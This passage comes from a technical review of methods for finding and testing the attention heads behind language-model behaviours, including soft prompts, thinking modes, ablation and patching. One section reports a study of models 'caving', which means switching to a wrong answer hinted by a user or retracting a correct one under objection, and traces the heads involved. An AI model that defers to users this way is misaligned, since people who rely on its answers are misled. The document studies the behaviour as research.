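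They then used the top three heads to guide further training, with smaller rewards for redundant steps and smaller penalties for essential ones. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 61.8% and its average answer shrank from 8,005 tokens to 3,114. The same training without the attention scores gave 62.2% and 4,046 tokens. Using the attention scores therefore shortened the answers by a further 23%, and the rest of the training accounts for the gain in accuracy.

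### Heads that encode correctness and heads that change the answer

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, tested whether the heads with the most accurate probes are good places to intervene. They asked three models to answer mathematics problems without showing any working. Before the model wrote its answer, they recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then grouped the outputs by whether the answer turned out to be right, and computed a correctness direction for each head from the two averages:

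$$\theta_h = \frac{\mu_h^+ - \mu_h^-}{\lVert \mu_h^+ - \mu_h^- \rVert}$$

Nearly every head has such a direction, because two averages are almost never identical. To find the heads that could affect the answer, Dutta and colleagues estimated what would happen to the first word if they pushed each head along its direction. Let $\Delta p$ be the frequency of each first token among correct answers minus its frequency among incorrect ones. If $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for each word, and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the head's outputs along $\theta_h$, the head's score is

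$$s_h = \langle W_U^\top \Delta p,\; W_O^h\, \sigma_h \theta_h \rangle$$

This is the alignment score from earlier, with $u = W_U^\top \Delta p$, applied to a change in the head's output. Dutta and colleagues pushed the eight highest-scoring heads along their directions while the model answered. For comparison, they also tried inference-time intervention, doing the same with the eight heads whose probes best predicted correctness.

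| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Heads with best probes | Heads chosen by COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

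Steering the heads with the best probes usually made the model worse, so steering a head that encodes correctness won't necessarily improve the answer. The comparison favours COMPASS in one respect, because Dutta and colleagues chose its layers using 300 separate problems, while the probe method picked heads from the whole model.

Their test with random heads is better controlled because all the heads came from the same layers. On MATH-500, steering the chosen heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, or 21 more problems out of 500. Steering random heads gave 41.1%. The effect is smaller than the table suggests, but it depends on which heads they steered. On GSM8K, steering a single head raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, more than half the gain from steering all eight.

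These heads seem to control how the answer begins. Correct answers tended to start with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign, so the score favours heads that make "To" more likely. A steered model writes something like "To find the total milk collected", and then works through the problem. "Okay" has a similar effect in Qwen3. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search for the best layers selected only the last one. No later layer can attend to what those heads add, so steering them can affect the reasoning only by changing which words the model writes. The paper's subtitle, "Finding Where Reasoning Lives", is therefore an overstatement, at least for Llama.

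The score is also limited because it counts only a head's direct effect on the next word and leaves out anything later layers do with the head's output. This may not always matter. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compared a direct-effect score with one that includes later layers, and steering worked about equally well with either selection. Steering a random half of the heads worked much worse, and steering only the heads that the direct score had rejected worked worse still. But a soft token can start to act in the early layers, where a head may influence the answer mainly through later layers, and a direct-effect score could easily miss such a head.

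### Choosing among 1,152 heads

With 36 layers of 32 heads, some heads will differ between conditions by chance. If a researcher tests all 1,152 heads at the usual 5% level and none really differs, about 58 will still appear to differ, since $0.05 \times 1{,}152 = 57.6$.

If 40 heads do differ and the test detects 80% of them, the shortlist will contain those 32 heads and about 56 of the other 1,112, so nearly two thirds of it will be false positives.

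The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a head passes only if its p-value is below $0.05/1{,}152$, or about 0.00004. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss many heads that really differ. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and misses somewhat fewer because it relaxes the threshold step by step as heads pass.

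Taking the top ten heads without any test doesn't avoid the problem, because ten heads will rank highest even if all the differences are noise. If that noise were independent across heads, the largest of the 1,152 differences would typically be about 3.3 standard errors above zero. That head would look convincing on its own, but its expected difference on new prompts would be zero.

The remedy is to choose heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) did this in *Counting on Thinking*, a study of how models count. They showed a model a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The model answered either directly or after thinking, and the conversation up to that point was identical in both cases.

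Xue and colleagues wanted to know which letters the model attended to when it answered. They split the conversations in half. In one half, they ranked the heads in five layers by attention to the letters during thinking runs, and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention. They then measured those heads' attention in the other half, using the same heads for both modes, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

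When the model answered directly, the last few letters affected its answer far more than the rest, but when it thought first, all the letters mattered almost equally. Yet in both modes, the selected heads attended mainly to the first and last letters when the model answered. In the examples that Xue and colleagues examined, the thinking model had already gone back through the letters and written down its counts, and its answer drew on those counts.

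The heads were the same in both modes and were selected using separate conversations, so neither noise in the selection nor a different choice of heads can explain this result. However, the selection is biased because it used only thinking runs, and it could have missed a head that attends to the letters only when the model answers directly.

Held-out prompts protect against noise but not against a badly chosen score. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, by their attention to the part of an image that a question asks about. When they ranked the heads on two random halves of the same data, the top 100 lists shared 96 to 99 heads. They then made one change at a time:

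| Change | Heads still in the top 100 (median) |
|---|---|
| Different set of images | 84 |
| Different type of question | 55 |
| Attention measured from different positions | 49 |

The last change, for example, was from the final token of the prompt to the words of the question. So a ranking can be almost perfectly repeatable even though half of it depends on a choice that many researchers would make without much thought. For a soft token, it would be worth ranking the heads separately from the final token of the prompt, the first token of the answer and later tokens, then checking which heads appear in all three lists.

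### What else changes when a token is added

Even a difference that holds up on new prompts may have little to do with what the soft token does. Adding a soft token shifts every later token by one position. If the soft token comes first, it may also become an attention sink, and the heads that use it as one would rank near the top by attention.

A difference in response length can create a contrast in attention by itself. Qwen3-8B writes about 4,062 tokens on an AIME24 problem with thinking off and 11,395 with thinking on. If a head always spreads its attention evenly, a control token in a 100-token prompt gets an average weight of about 0.0009 over the shorter answer and 0.0004 over the longer one. This twofold difference comes from the length of the answers, not from the head responding to the control token.

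Adjusting for length can create the opposite problem, especially with a fixed cut-off, because the same attention weight gives a higher ratio in a longer text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a ratio much like attention lift and assigns a head to a class only if its ratio is at least 30. A weight of 0.1 on one token gives a ratio of about 10 in a text of 100 tokens, which fails, and about 100 in a text of 1,000 tokens, which passes.

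The words of the response differ too, so heads that respond to "wait" will behave differently between the modes regardless of how they respond to the control token. Other settings can also change unnoticed. Xue and colleagues point out that their Qwen models used different sampling settings with thinking on and off, so their comparison includes that change.

Researchers can remove differences in text and length by feeding the model the same finished response under each condition. They can then compare the heads token by token, with the conditions differing only in what comes before the response.

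But this hides any effect that works through the model's choice of words, which may be most of the effect in COMPASS. It can also put the model in an unnatural situation, such as reading a long chain of reasoning after empty think tags. Using some responses from each condition would show whether the ranking depends on which condition the text came from. Scores at the first generated token, as in Yan and colleagues' study, are a useful addition because they need no supplied text.

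### A better contrast for a learned token

A run without the soft token is the obvious baseline, but it differs in too many ways. It would be better to put other things in the same place and run the model on identical response text:

| In place of the learned tokens | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Norm-matched random tokens | The head responds to something that training put into the vectors |
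| The learned tokens in shuffled order | The order of the tokens matters to the head |
| A written instruction for the same behaviour | The head responds to the soft tokens in particular |
| A neutral instruction | The head responds to more than the presence of extra text |

With a single soft token, one can shuffle only the numbers inside its vector, which leaves the vector's norm unchanged. The written instruction may take up a different number of positions than the soft token, so the neutral instruction should have as many tokens as the written instruction.

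Heads that respond similarly to the learned tokens and the written instruction, but differently to the random tokens, are the best candidates for producing the behaviour that the learned tokens and the instruction share. A head that responds only to the learned tokens might contribute to the same output through a different mechanism, or only to a side effect. Radevski and colleagues' steering tokens, which imitate written instructions, would suit this test well.

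*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) already uses part of this design. It studies a soft prompt that improves the performance of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, on mathematics. It compares the soft prompt with two instructions to check the work, with a neutral instruction, and with a high reasoning-effort setting, using the same 200 responses from a teacher model in every condition. The length and wording of the responses therefore can't explain a difference between conditions, and the same set-up would work for ranking heads.

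Several random tokens are necessary, because one might happen to resemble the learned token or to have an unusual effect of its own. Kadir and Sonntag use a simple rule for random comparisons that carries over to this case. If $b$ out of $R$ random tokens score at least as high as the learned one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random tokens, the p-value can't go below 0.048. To pass a Bonferroni correction over all 1,152 heads, the learned token would have to beat 23,039 random ones. Fewer are needed if half of the prompts are used to shortlist ten heads and only those heads are tested on the other half. The threshold is then $0.05/10 = 0.005$, which can be reached with 199 new random tokens.

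A second contrast can remove heads that respond to something more general. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) did this when studying how models track what a character believes. It took the top 32 heads from one ranking and dropped those that were also in the top 22 of a related ranking, which left 22 heads. For a soft token, one could rank the heads by their response to the neutral instruction and remove the highest-ranked ones from the shortlist.

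No published study appears to have ranked heads with and without a learned soft token. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared attention between input formats, but the maps described earlier pool all the heads. In the closest work, *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital or labelling the sentiment of a review. The training resembles prompt tuning, but they added the vector to the residual stream at an existing position, usually the last prompt token, instead of giving it its own position.

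They found that in Llama3.1-8B the vector works mainly through the value and output matrices of later attention heads, and that a small set of "key heads" matters most. They also criticised earlier work for choosing heads by removing them one at a time, because the effect of removing one head can depend on the others. Ranking by contrast has the same weakness, since it scores each head separately.

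Their result makes it plausible that a few heads also produce most of a soft token's effect, but these may not be the heads that matter for an added vector. A vector added to the last token is already at the position that produces the answer and can change that position's queries directly, whereas a soft token has no effect until other positions attend to it. The difference also appears in their performance on a sentiment task, where Yang, Cho and colleagues' vector reached 92.9% and a prefix in the first layer reached 85.7% with the same number of trained values.

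## Testing selected heads by intervention

To find out which shortlisted heads contribute to the behaviour, a researcher has to change what a head does and see whether the output changes. A head is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if supplying its output produces the behaviour. Often a test can establish only that the head can affect the output, which is a weak claim because a large enough disturbance to almost any head will change it somehow.

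### What each intervention changes

In the earlier example of a head whose value vectors are single numbers, adding a soft token changed the head's output from 5 to 12.5 on one question and from −5 to 7.5 on another. The table shows what common interventions would do to this head on the first question.

| Intervention | Head's output | What a change in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | |
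| Zero ablation | 0 | The head is needed |
| Mean ablation, averaging both questions with the token | 10 | The head's information about the question is needed |
| Mean ablation, averaging both questions without the token | 0 | The head is needed, for the token or the question |
| Resampled ablation, from the other question with the token | 7.5 | The head's information about the question is needed |
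| Patching from the same question without the token | 5 | The head's response to the token is needed |
| Patching the other way, into the run without the token | 12.5 instead of 5 | The head's response to the token suffices |
| Masking attention to the token | 5 | The head's attention to the token is needed |
| Halving the token's weight before the weights are rescaled | 10 | The head's attention to the token can affect the output |
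| A learned gate of 0.3 on the head | 3.75 | Depends on the training objective |

Zero, mean and resampled ablation all test whether a head is needed, but the replacement output determines which of the head's contributions is tested. Averaging over inputs that include the soft token preserves most of the token's effect on the head, so the behaviour may persist. Averaging over inputs without the token removes both that effect and the information the head carried about the question. A mean ablation result for a soft token is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which inputs were averaged.

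Activation patching can isolate the token's contribution because the runs with and without the token contain the same question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations. They stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Copying a head's output from the run without the token into the run with it tests whether the head's response to the token is necessary, while copying in the other direction tests whether that response is sufficient.

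"Suffices" here means only that a head's output can restore the behaviour. A head in layer 30 received the effects of every earlier layer in its original run, so its output may restore the behaviour even if the important computation happened in layer 10.

Masking sets the token's attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes 0 and the other weights increase to keep the sum at 1. In the first layer, this gives the same output as patching from the run without the token. In later layers the output may differ, because other positions still hold information they have already picked up from the token. Masking a token in every head and layer is close to deleting it, so researchers learn little about heads that way. They learn more by masking it only in certain heads, layers or positions.

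Attention scaling is a gradual version of masking. Adding $\log \lambda$ to the token's score changes its weight from $a$ to

$$a' = \frac{\lambda a}{1 - a + \lambda a}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ is equivalent to masking. Results at other values show only that attention to the token can affect the output, although behaviour that changes smoothly with $\lambda$ is better evidence than a result at a single value.

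### Heads that read a cue and heads that write the answer

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied several of these methods to written cues that point to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question without giving evidence, such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta and colleagues call it caving when a model that would otherwise answer correctly switches to the cued option.

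They patched one head at a time across a band of middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, they replaced the head's output with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many switched answers this reversed, then patched the top eight together. This reversed 92% of switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Each of these models had 151 to 156 switches, most of which were not used to choose the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was more spread out, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

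The same heads respond to several kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues also tested a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. When they selected heads in Llama and Gemma without using one kind of cue, patching those heads still reversed 60 to 98% of the switches that cue caused. So the heads' joint response to the cue is necessary for most switches in these models. Showing that it is sufficient would require patching in the opposite direction, from the run with the cue into the run without it.

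Attention entered only when they labelled the heads. They called a head a reader if its strongest attention fell most often on the letter of the cued option. They called it a writer if patching it reversed many switches and its strongest attention usually fell elsewhere. The two groups turned out to be very unequal. In one test, Gupta and colleagues made an untuned Llama-3.1-8B cave by putting either eight ordinary dialogue turns or three multiple-choice examples before the question, and then patched each group:

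| Heads patched | Switches reversed, dialogue turns (122) | Switches reversed, examples (186) |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 2% | 3% |
| Three writers | 48% | 54% |
| All six | 53% | 60% |
| Six random heads (average) | 2% | 1% |

A ranking by attention to the cue would have put the readers near the top, although patching them had about as little effect as patching random heads. It would have missed the writers, because a head can respond to a cue without attending to it. An earlier head may have copied the information to another position that the writer attends to. Or an earlier head may have changed the vector at the answer position, which changes the writer's query and makes it attend to a different option. A ranking by attention to a soft token would likewise miss heads that respond to the token without attending to it.

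There is less evidence that the readers pass information to the writers, as their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only 1 when they also held the writers at their original outputs. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, but only 3 with the writers held. The writers therefore pass on contributions from many heads, including the readers.

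Attention to the cued letter may also partly result from choosing that option. With no cue in the prompt, the readers in two models focused on that letter in 22 to 47% of cases where the model was about to choose it, compared with 4% of cases where it was about to answer correctly.

Another experiment shows that the readers' attention can matter little on its own. Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public training checkpoints, responds more strongly to cues after its final stage of training. Gupta and colleagues scaled the readers' attention to the cue in one checkpoint to match the other's. This changed the attention but did not move the model's response to cues towards the other checkpoint's. Scaling attention in all heads of the six layers below the readers moved the response most of the way.

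One study used masking on models that give a correct answer and retract it when the user objects. Blocking attention to the objection and the reply that followed it, in six layers chosen in advance, cut retractions from 37% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 1% in Gemma-2-2b. Blocking the same attention in six random layers made no difference, so the information has to pass through the chosen layers.

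In Gemma-2-2b, scaling attention to the cue in every head with $\lambda = 0.1$ removed 75% of the caving that a wrong cue adds, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue adds.

### When two heads do the same job

Hardly any of the eight heads matters on its own, although they matter as a group. Gupta and colleagues replaced individual heads, one at a time, with their mean output. In four of five models, the best of the 40 to 50 heads they tried lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than a random head did.

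As a toy example, suppose heads A and B each add 1 to a signal when a soft token is present, and the model reasons at length whenever the signal is at least 1.

| Condition | Signal | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token present | 2 | Yes |
| Token present, A removed | 1 | Yes |
| Token present, B removed | 1 | Yes |
| Token present, both removed | 0 | No |
| No token, A's output copied in | 1 | Yes |
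| No token, B's output copied in | 1 | Yes |

Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Copying each head's output separately into the run without the token would show that both do. If the threshold were 2, removing either head would stop the long reasoning, and copying in either one alone would do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case OR and the second AND, and one has to patch in both directions to tell them apart. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) built a similar two-head model and ran three automated search methods on it. The methods found both heads in the AND case when they searched by removal, and in the OR case when they searched by restoration.

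Papers can use "redundant" in different senses. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divides the effect of removing two heads together by the sum of their separate effects, and calls the pair redundant if the ratio is below 1. For one pair, the joint effect was 0.004 and the sum was 0.019. In the toy case, the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is large, so A and B would count as synergistic under this rule, even though each can fully replace the other.

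Ablation is more complicated in real models because later components can change what they do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer's output made another layer compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy a name into the answer. Removing them leads to self-repair, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two later heads that normally suppress the name.

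Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds straight to the score of the correct next token, leaving out anything later layers do with its output. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

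If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation is called self-repair. A test on a million tokens in Pythia-1B, a small open model, found partial self-repair for many heads. The amount varied so much from token to token that no simple correction would work, and sometimes the score rose after a head was removed.

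Perhaps 30% of the compensation involves no backup head. Before predicting a word, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division than they would have been with the head in place.

Self-repair makes a head look less important than it is, but it seldom hides a large effect completely. Researchers usually address this by removing heads cumulatively and comparing the effect with that of removing control heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method on heads involved in completing abstract patterns, taking each control from the same layer. The probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero as the selected heads were removed, whereas removing other heads had little effect until almost all of them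 were gone.

Sometimes no small group of heads is responsible for a behavior. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied a model that keeps relying on familiar names after the researchers swap them. Replacing the outputs of the ten most influential heads with their means lowered the rate of this error only from 75.0% to 66.9%, and replacing twenty lowered it to 65.0%.

### Learning which heads matter

Testing every combination of 1,152 heads is impossible, but gradient descent can search for a good one. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train only the gates:

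$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ more probable. The second nudges every gate open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if it is negative. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to attention scaling. Nam and colleagues train the gates with each sign of $\lambda$. A head whose gate stays open both times helps the task, one whose gate stays closed both times interferes with it, and one whose gate opens or closes with the sign of $\lambda$ is irrelevant.

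The selection doesn't use attention weights, so the method can find writers as easily as readers. The heads that stay open under the closing push are together sufficient for the task, but each is necessary only in the sense that the others in the set can't do the task without it. In the toy case, the closing push would close either A or B and leave the other open, and which one stayed open could depend on chance.

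Something like this seems to happen in practice. Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times with different random seeds. For Llama-3.1-8B, these shares of heads counted as helpful:

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

They conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient and overlap little, so a list of "the syntax heads" from a single run would be one of many possible lists. Mathematics depends on a larger stable core of heads. However, the gates were fitted to finished solutions, so they show which heads make a given solution probable, and the model might not have written that solution itself.

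A variant of the method trains the gates to preserve performance on a task in one prompt format and destroy it in another. On the task of turning singular words into plurals, one set of gates cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with a written instruction, but only from 98% to 92% with worked examples. Training gates in the same way on a soft token and the instruction it imitates could show whether the two depend on separate heads.

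Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, test whether heads suffice. They run a model on prompts with ten worked examples and average each head's output at the last token. Then they give the model a question with no examples and blend in the stored average $t$ by a learned amount $\alpha$ for each head:

$$o \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

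After 400 training steps, most values of $\alpha$ were close to 0 or 1. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.1% across four benchmarks. Fully replacing the outputs of the heads with high $\alpha$ raised the average to 57.3%, and replacing those with low $\alpha$ lowered it to 6.2%.

The high-$\alpha$ heads are enough to convey the task, but they make up about half of the model's 1,024 heads, so the experiment does not isolate a small mechanism. Training gave the low-$\alpha$ heads low values because replacing their outputs didn't help, so they are not a neutral control.

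A better control kept the stored outputs the same and changed only the choice of heads. On a task of picking the one adjective from five words, accuracy was 94.3% with heads selected for that task and 3.3% with heads selected for picking the one verb from three words. The right heads evidently differ even between tasks that look similar, so heads that matter for one soft token may not matter for another.

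### Removing heads from Qwen3-8B

Few studies have tried head ablation on a model's thinking switch. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), Park, Jeong and Kang used gradients to estimate which connections inside Qwen3-8B mattered with thinking on and with thinking off. They found no heads that were active only in thinking mode, and many that were active only with thinking off. They suggest that these extra heads compensate for the missing reasoning. To test their role, they set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero, or halved them:

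| Condition | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0% | 73.3% | 89.1% | 63.1% | 93.8% |
| Thinking off | 30.0% | 13.3% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 81.4% |
| Thinking off, heads removed | 36.6% | 20.0% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 83.6% |
| Thinking off, heads halved | 20.0% | 23.3% | 56.6% | 51.0% | 81.8% |

AIME24 has 30 questions, so the rise from 30.0% to 36.6% means 11 correct answers instead of 9. The gain on AIME25 is also two questions. With 30 questions and a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 8 points, which is larger than either gain. The paper describes averaging over several answers per question, which would reduce the error somewhat, but every AIME score in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 30, as one would expect if each question were answered only once.

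The pattern across conditions also looks like noise. If removing the heads helps on AIME24, halving them should probably help a little, but it lowered the score by three questions. The table also has no random heads for comparison. Such a comparison matters because, in the same paper's test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the supposed reasoning heads and removing heads associated with the original model each raised the AIME24 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

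Even if the gains are real, they are hard to reconcile with the idea of compensation, since removing heads that compensate for something should make the model worse. Park, Jeong and Kang argue that the heads help the model explore. When they drew up to 64 answers per AIME24 question, the intact model was slightly more likely to produce a correct one. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from the same 30 questions.

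They chose zero ablation partly because mean ablation showed little difference between their two groups of heads. In a pilot on the smaller DeepSeek model, replacing either group's outputs with their mean lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation may be too blunt to reveal a difference, or the groups may matter equally and zero ablation may separate them for some other reason.

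### Unnatural activations

One such reason is that the rest of the network may never have received an output near zero from that head. Suppose a head's output is always between 9 and 11. Later layers will have adapted to a value near 10, so setting it to 0 removes a constant they rely on as well as any information in the variation. The model may then fail for a reason unrelated to any information the head carries about the soft token. Replacing the output with its mean, 10, would remove only the variation.

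Removing a head can also appear to help the model. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been adding to it, solely because of how the final layer normalization rescales the residual stream.

Means and patched activations can also be unnatural. The average of several long vectors that point in different directions is a short vector that the head might never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the network's normal range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching succeeded through a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Such a patch would show that the inserted vector can produce the behaviour,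 but not that the model normally produces it that way.

A soft token has no obvious natural baseline, because the model was never trained on that vector. Replacing a head's output with its mean over ordinary text could push the head further from its usual state than the soft token does. It is probably safer to use the head's output on the same question with a neutral instruction or a norm-matched random token in place of the soft token. It also helps to apply the same intervention to random heads in the same layers and to read some of the answers, since the result is not evidence about reasoning if the model has started repeating itself.

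### From one answer token to thousands

Gupta and colleagues mostly read the model's answer from its scores for the option letters at a single position. This reading matched the letter the tuned models wrote on 94 to 100% of prompts. Patching the heads had a weaker effect when the answer was longer than a letter. On open questions, it reversed 15.6% of switched answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% (4 of 56) in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best random set reversed only one fewer answer. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, caving on arithmetic problems fell from 84% to 10%.

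Park, Kim and colleagues also intervened only once, at the last token of the prompt, and did not evaluate multi-step reasoning or long generation. The effect can last if it changes the first words, as "Okay" does in Qwen3, or if later positions keep attending to the altered position. It can also fade as the model writes thousands of tokens.

Intervening at every token creates the opposite problem, because small amounts of damage add up. If an ablation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the solution at each token, it will derail 63% of solutions that are 10,000 tokens long. A head could then appear essential to reasoning even though removing it has almost no effect on any one step.

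In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on twelve tasks. They then copied the keys and values of the prompt, and in some runs those of the answer too, between each fine-tuned model and its original. They scored complete written answers, using 860 to 3,000 for each figure. One task was to reason step by step even when told not to. In the two Qwen models, copying the fine-tuned model's keys and values into the original was enough to produce this behavior, and copying the original's into the fine-tuned model mostly stopped it. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying into the original also produced the behavior, but copying into the fine-tuned model did not stop it. Skills such as converting a sentence into a structured record mostly did not transfer.

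The method intervenes on all heads together, so it cannot identify which ones matter. It does show that keys and values at prompt positions can change a long answer, and a soft prompt also acts through keys and values at its own positions. Much of the effect came from a few positions, especially fixed tokens of the chat template. When Loos and Eberle also replaced the keys and values of the answer, 17 to 41% of answers for one task collapsed into repetition, so a falling score there partly reflects this breakdown.

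If a head seems to control reasoning length, researchers can test whether it acts only at the start or throughout by changing when they ablate it. They could ablate the head only during the first hundred tokens in one run, and only after them in another. If only the first ablation shortens the answer, the head affects how the reasoning starts, and the text already written keeps it going.

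## What interventions show about soft prompts that change reasoning

Few researchers have intervened on trained soft prompts, and two papers from 2026 contain most of the evidence. One studies a soft prompt that improves a model's long mathematical solutions, and the other soft prompts that make models give wrong answers to short logic problems. Both trace the effect to layers and groups of positions, but neither tests individual attention heads.

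### A soft prompt that imitates a reinforcement-trained model

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* starts from two versions of a model, one before and one after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The later version serves as teacher and the earlier one as student. The researchers collect correct solutions from the teacher and train 256 soft tokens, placed before the question, to make those solutions probable for the frozen student. For a question $x$, a solution $y$ and a soft prompt $P$, the loss is

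$$-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})$$

In the pair built on GPT-OSS, the student averages 76.5% on three mathematics benchmarks and the teacher 90.2%. With its best soft prompt, the student reaches 89.7%, so vectors in the input close nearly all of the gap. The 89.7% may be slightly too high because the researchers picked that prompt by its score on the same benchmarks.

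To see what one such prompt had changed, they took 100 mathematics questions that it had not seen in training. Each model read the same finished solutions, and at every position they compared its next-token probabilities with the teacher's. The share of the gap that a model $A$ closes is

$$G(A) = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, A)}{\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)}\right)$$

where $T$ is the teacher and $S$ the student with nothing added.

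| Added to the student | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt after 180 training updates | 86.8% |
| Soft prompt after 40 updates | 78% |
| Soft prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check each result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify with a second method | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction | 1.1% |
| High reasoning-effort setting | 0.0% |

These figures come from solutions the teacher wrote. On solutions the student wrote, with or without the soft prompt, the trained prompt closed 86.5% of the gap.

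The soft prompt closed 87% of a gap averaged over all positions, and the text was the same in every condition. It must therefore still have been changing predictions well into the solutions, which could run to 32,768 tokens, unless nearly the whole gap lay in the opening words.

The soft prompt most often raised the probability of a question mark, "But" and "Check", and most often lowered that of paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". The researchers conclude that the soft prompt mainly makes the student question its intermediate results instead of stating them and moving on. This is reasonable, but the tokens come from only the 2,000 positions with the largest changes. The researchers didn't test whether the extra checks catch errors, or whether accuracy falls without them.

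They also conclude that what the prompt learned can't be put into words, because the checking instructions did so little. An instruction to question every result did no better than the untrained soft prompt and only one point better than a neutral instruction. But KL divergence measures how closely a model matches the teacher's exact choice of words, so an instruction could make the student check its work in different words and still close almost none of the gap. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the instructions, and it compares three handwritten ones with vectors trained for 180 rounds. Radevski and colleagues' steering tokens did closely match written instructions, but those instructions were their training target.

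### Which positions have to attend to it

To separate the soft prompt's direct route to the response from its route through the input, the researchers masked attention to it in 60 solutions, each cut to its first 4,096 tokens. They measured how much of the soft prompt's improvement survived:

$$K(A) = 100\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) - \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, A)}{\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) - \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S{+}P)}$$

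Here $S{+}P$ is the student with the soft prompt unmasked.

| Tokens that can attend to the soft prompt | Improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Response and input tokens | 100% |
| Response tokens only | 80% |
| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

The last row shows that the mask works. It also makes it unlikely that the soft prompt helps just by shifting the other tokens 256 positions, because a masked prompt shifts them too.

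The shares for the two routes add up to 113% because each is the improvement measured with the other route blocked, so any improvement that both routes can produce is counted twice. Such overlap is plausible because similar information could reach a response token directly from the soft prompt or through an altered input token.

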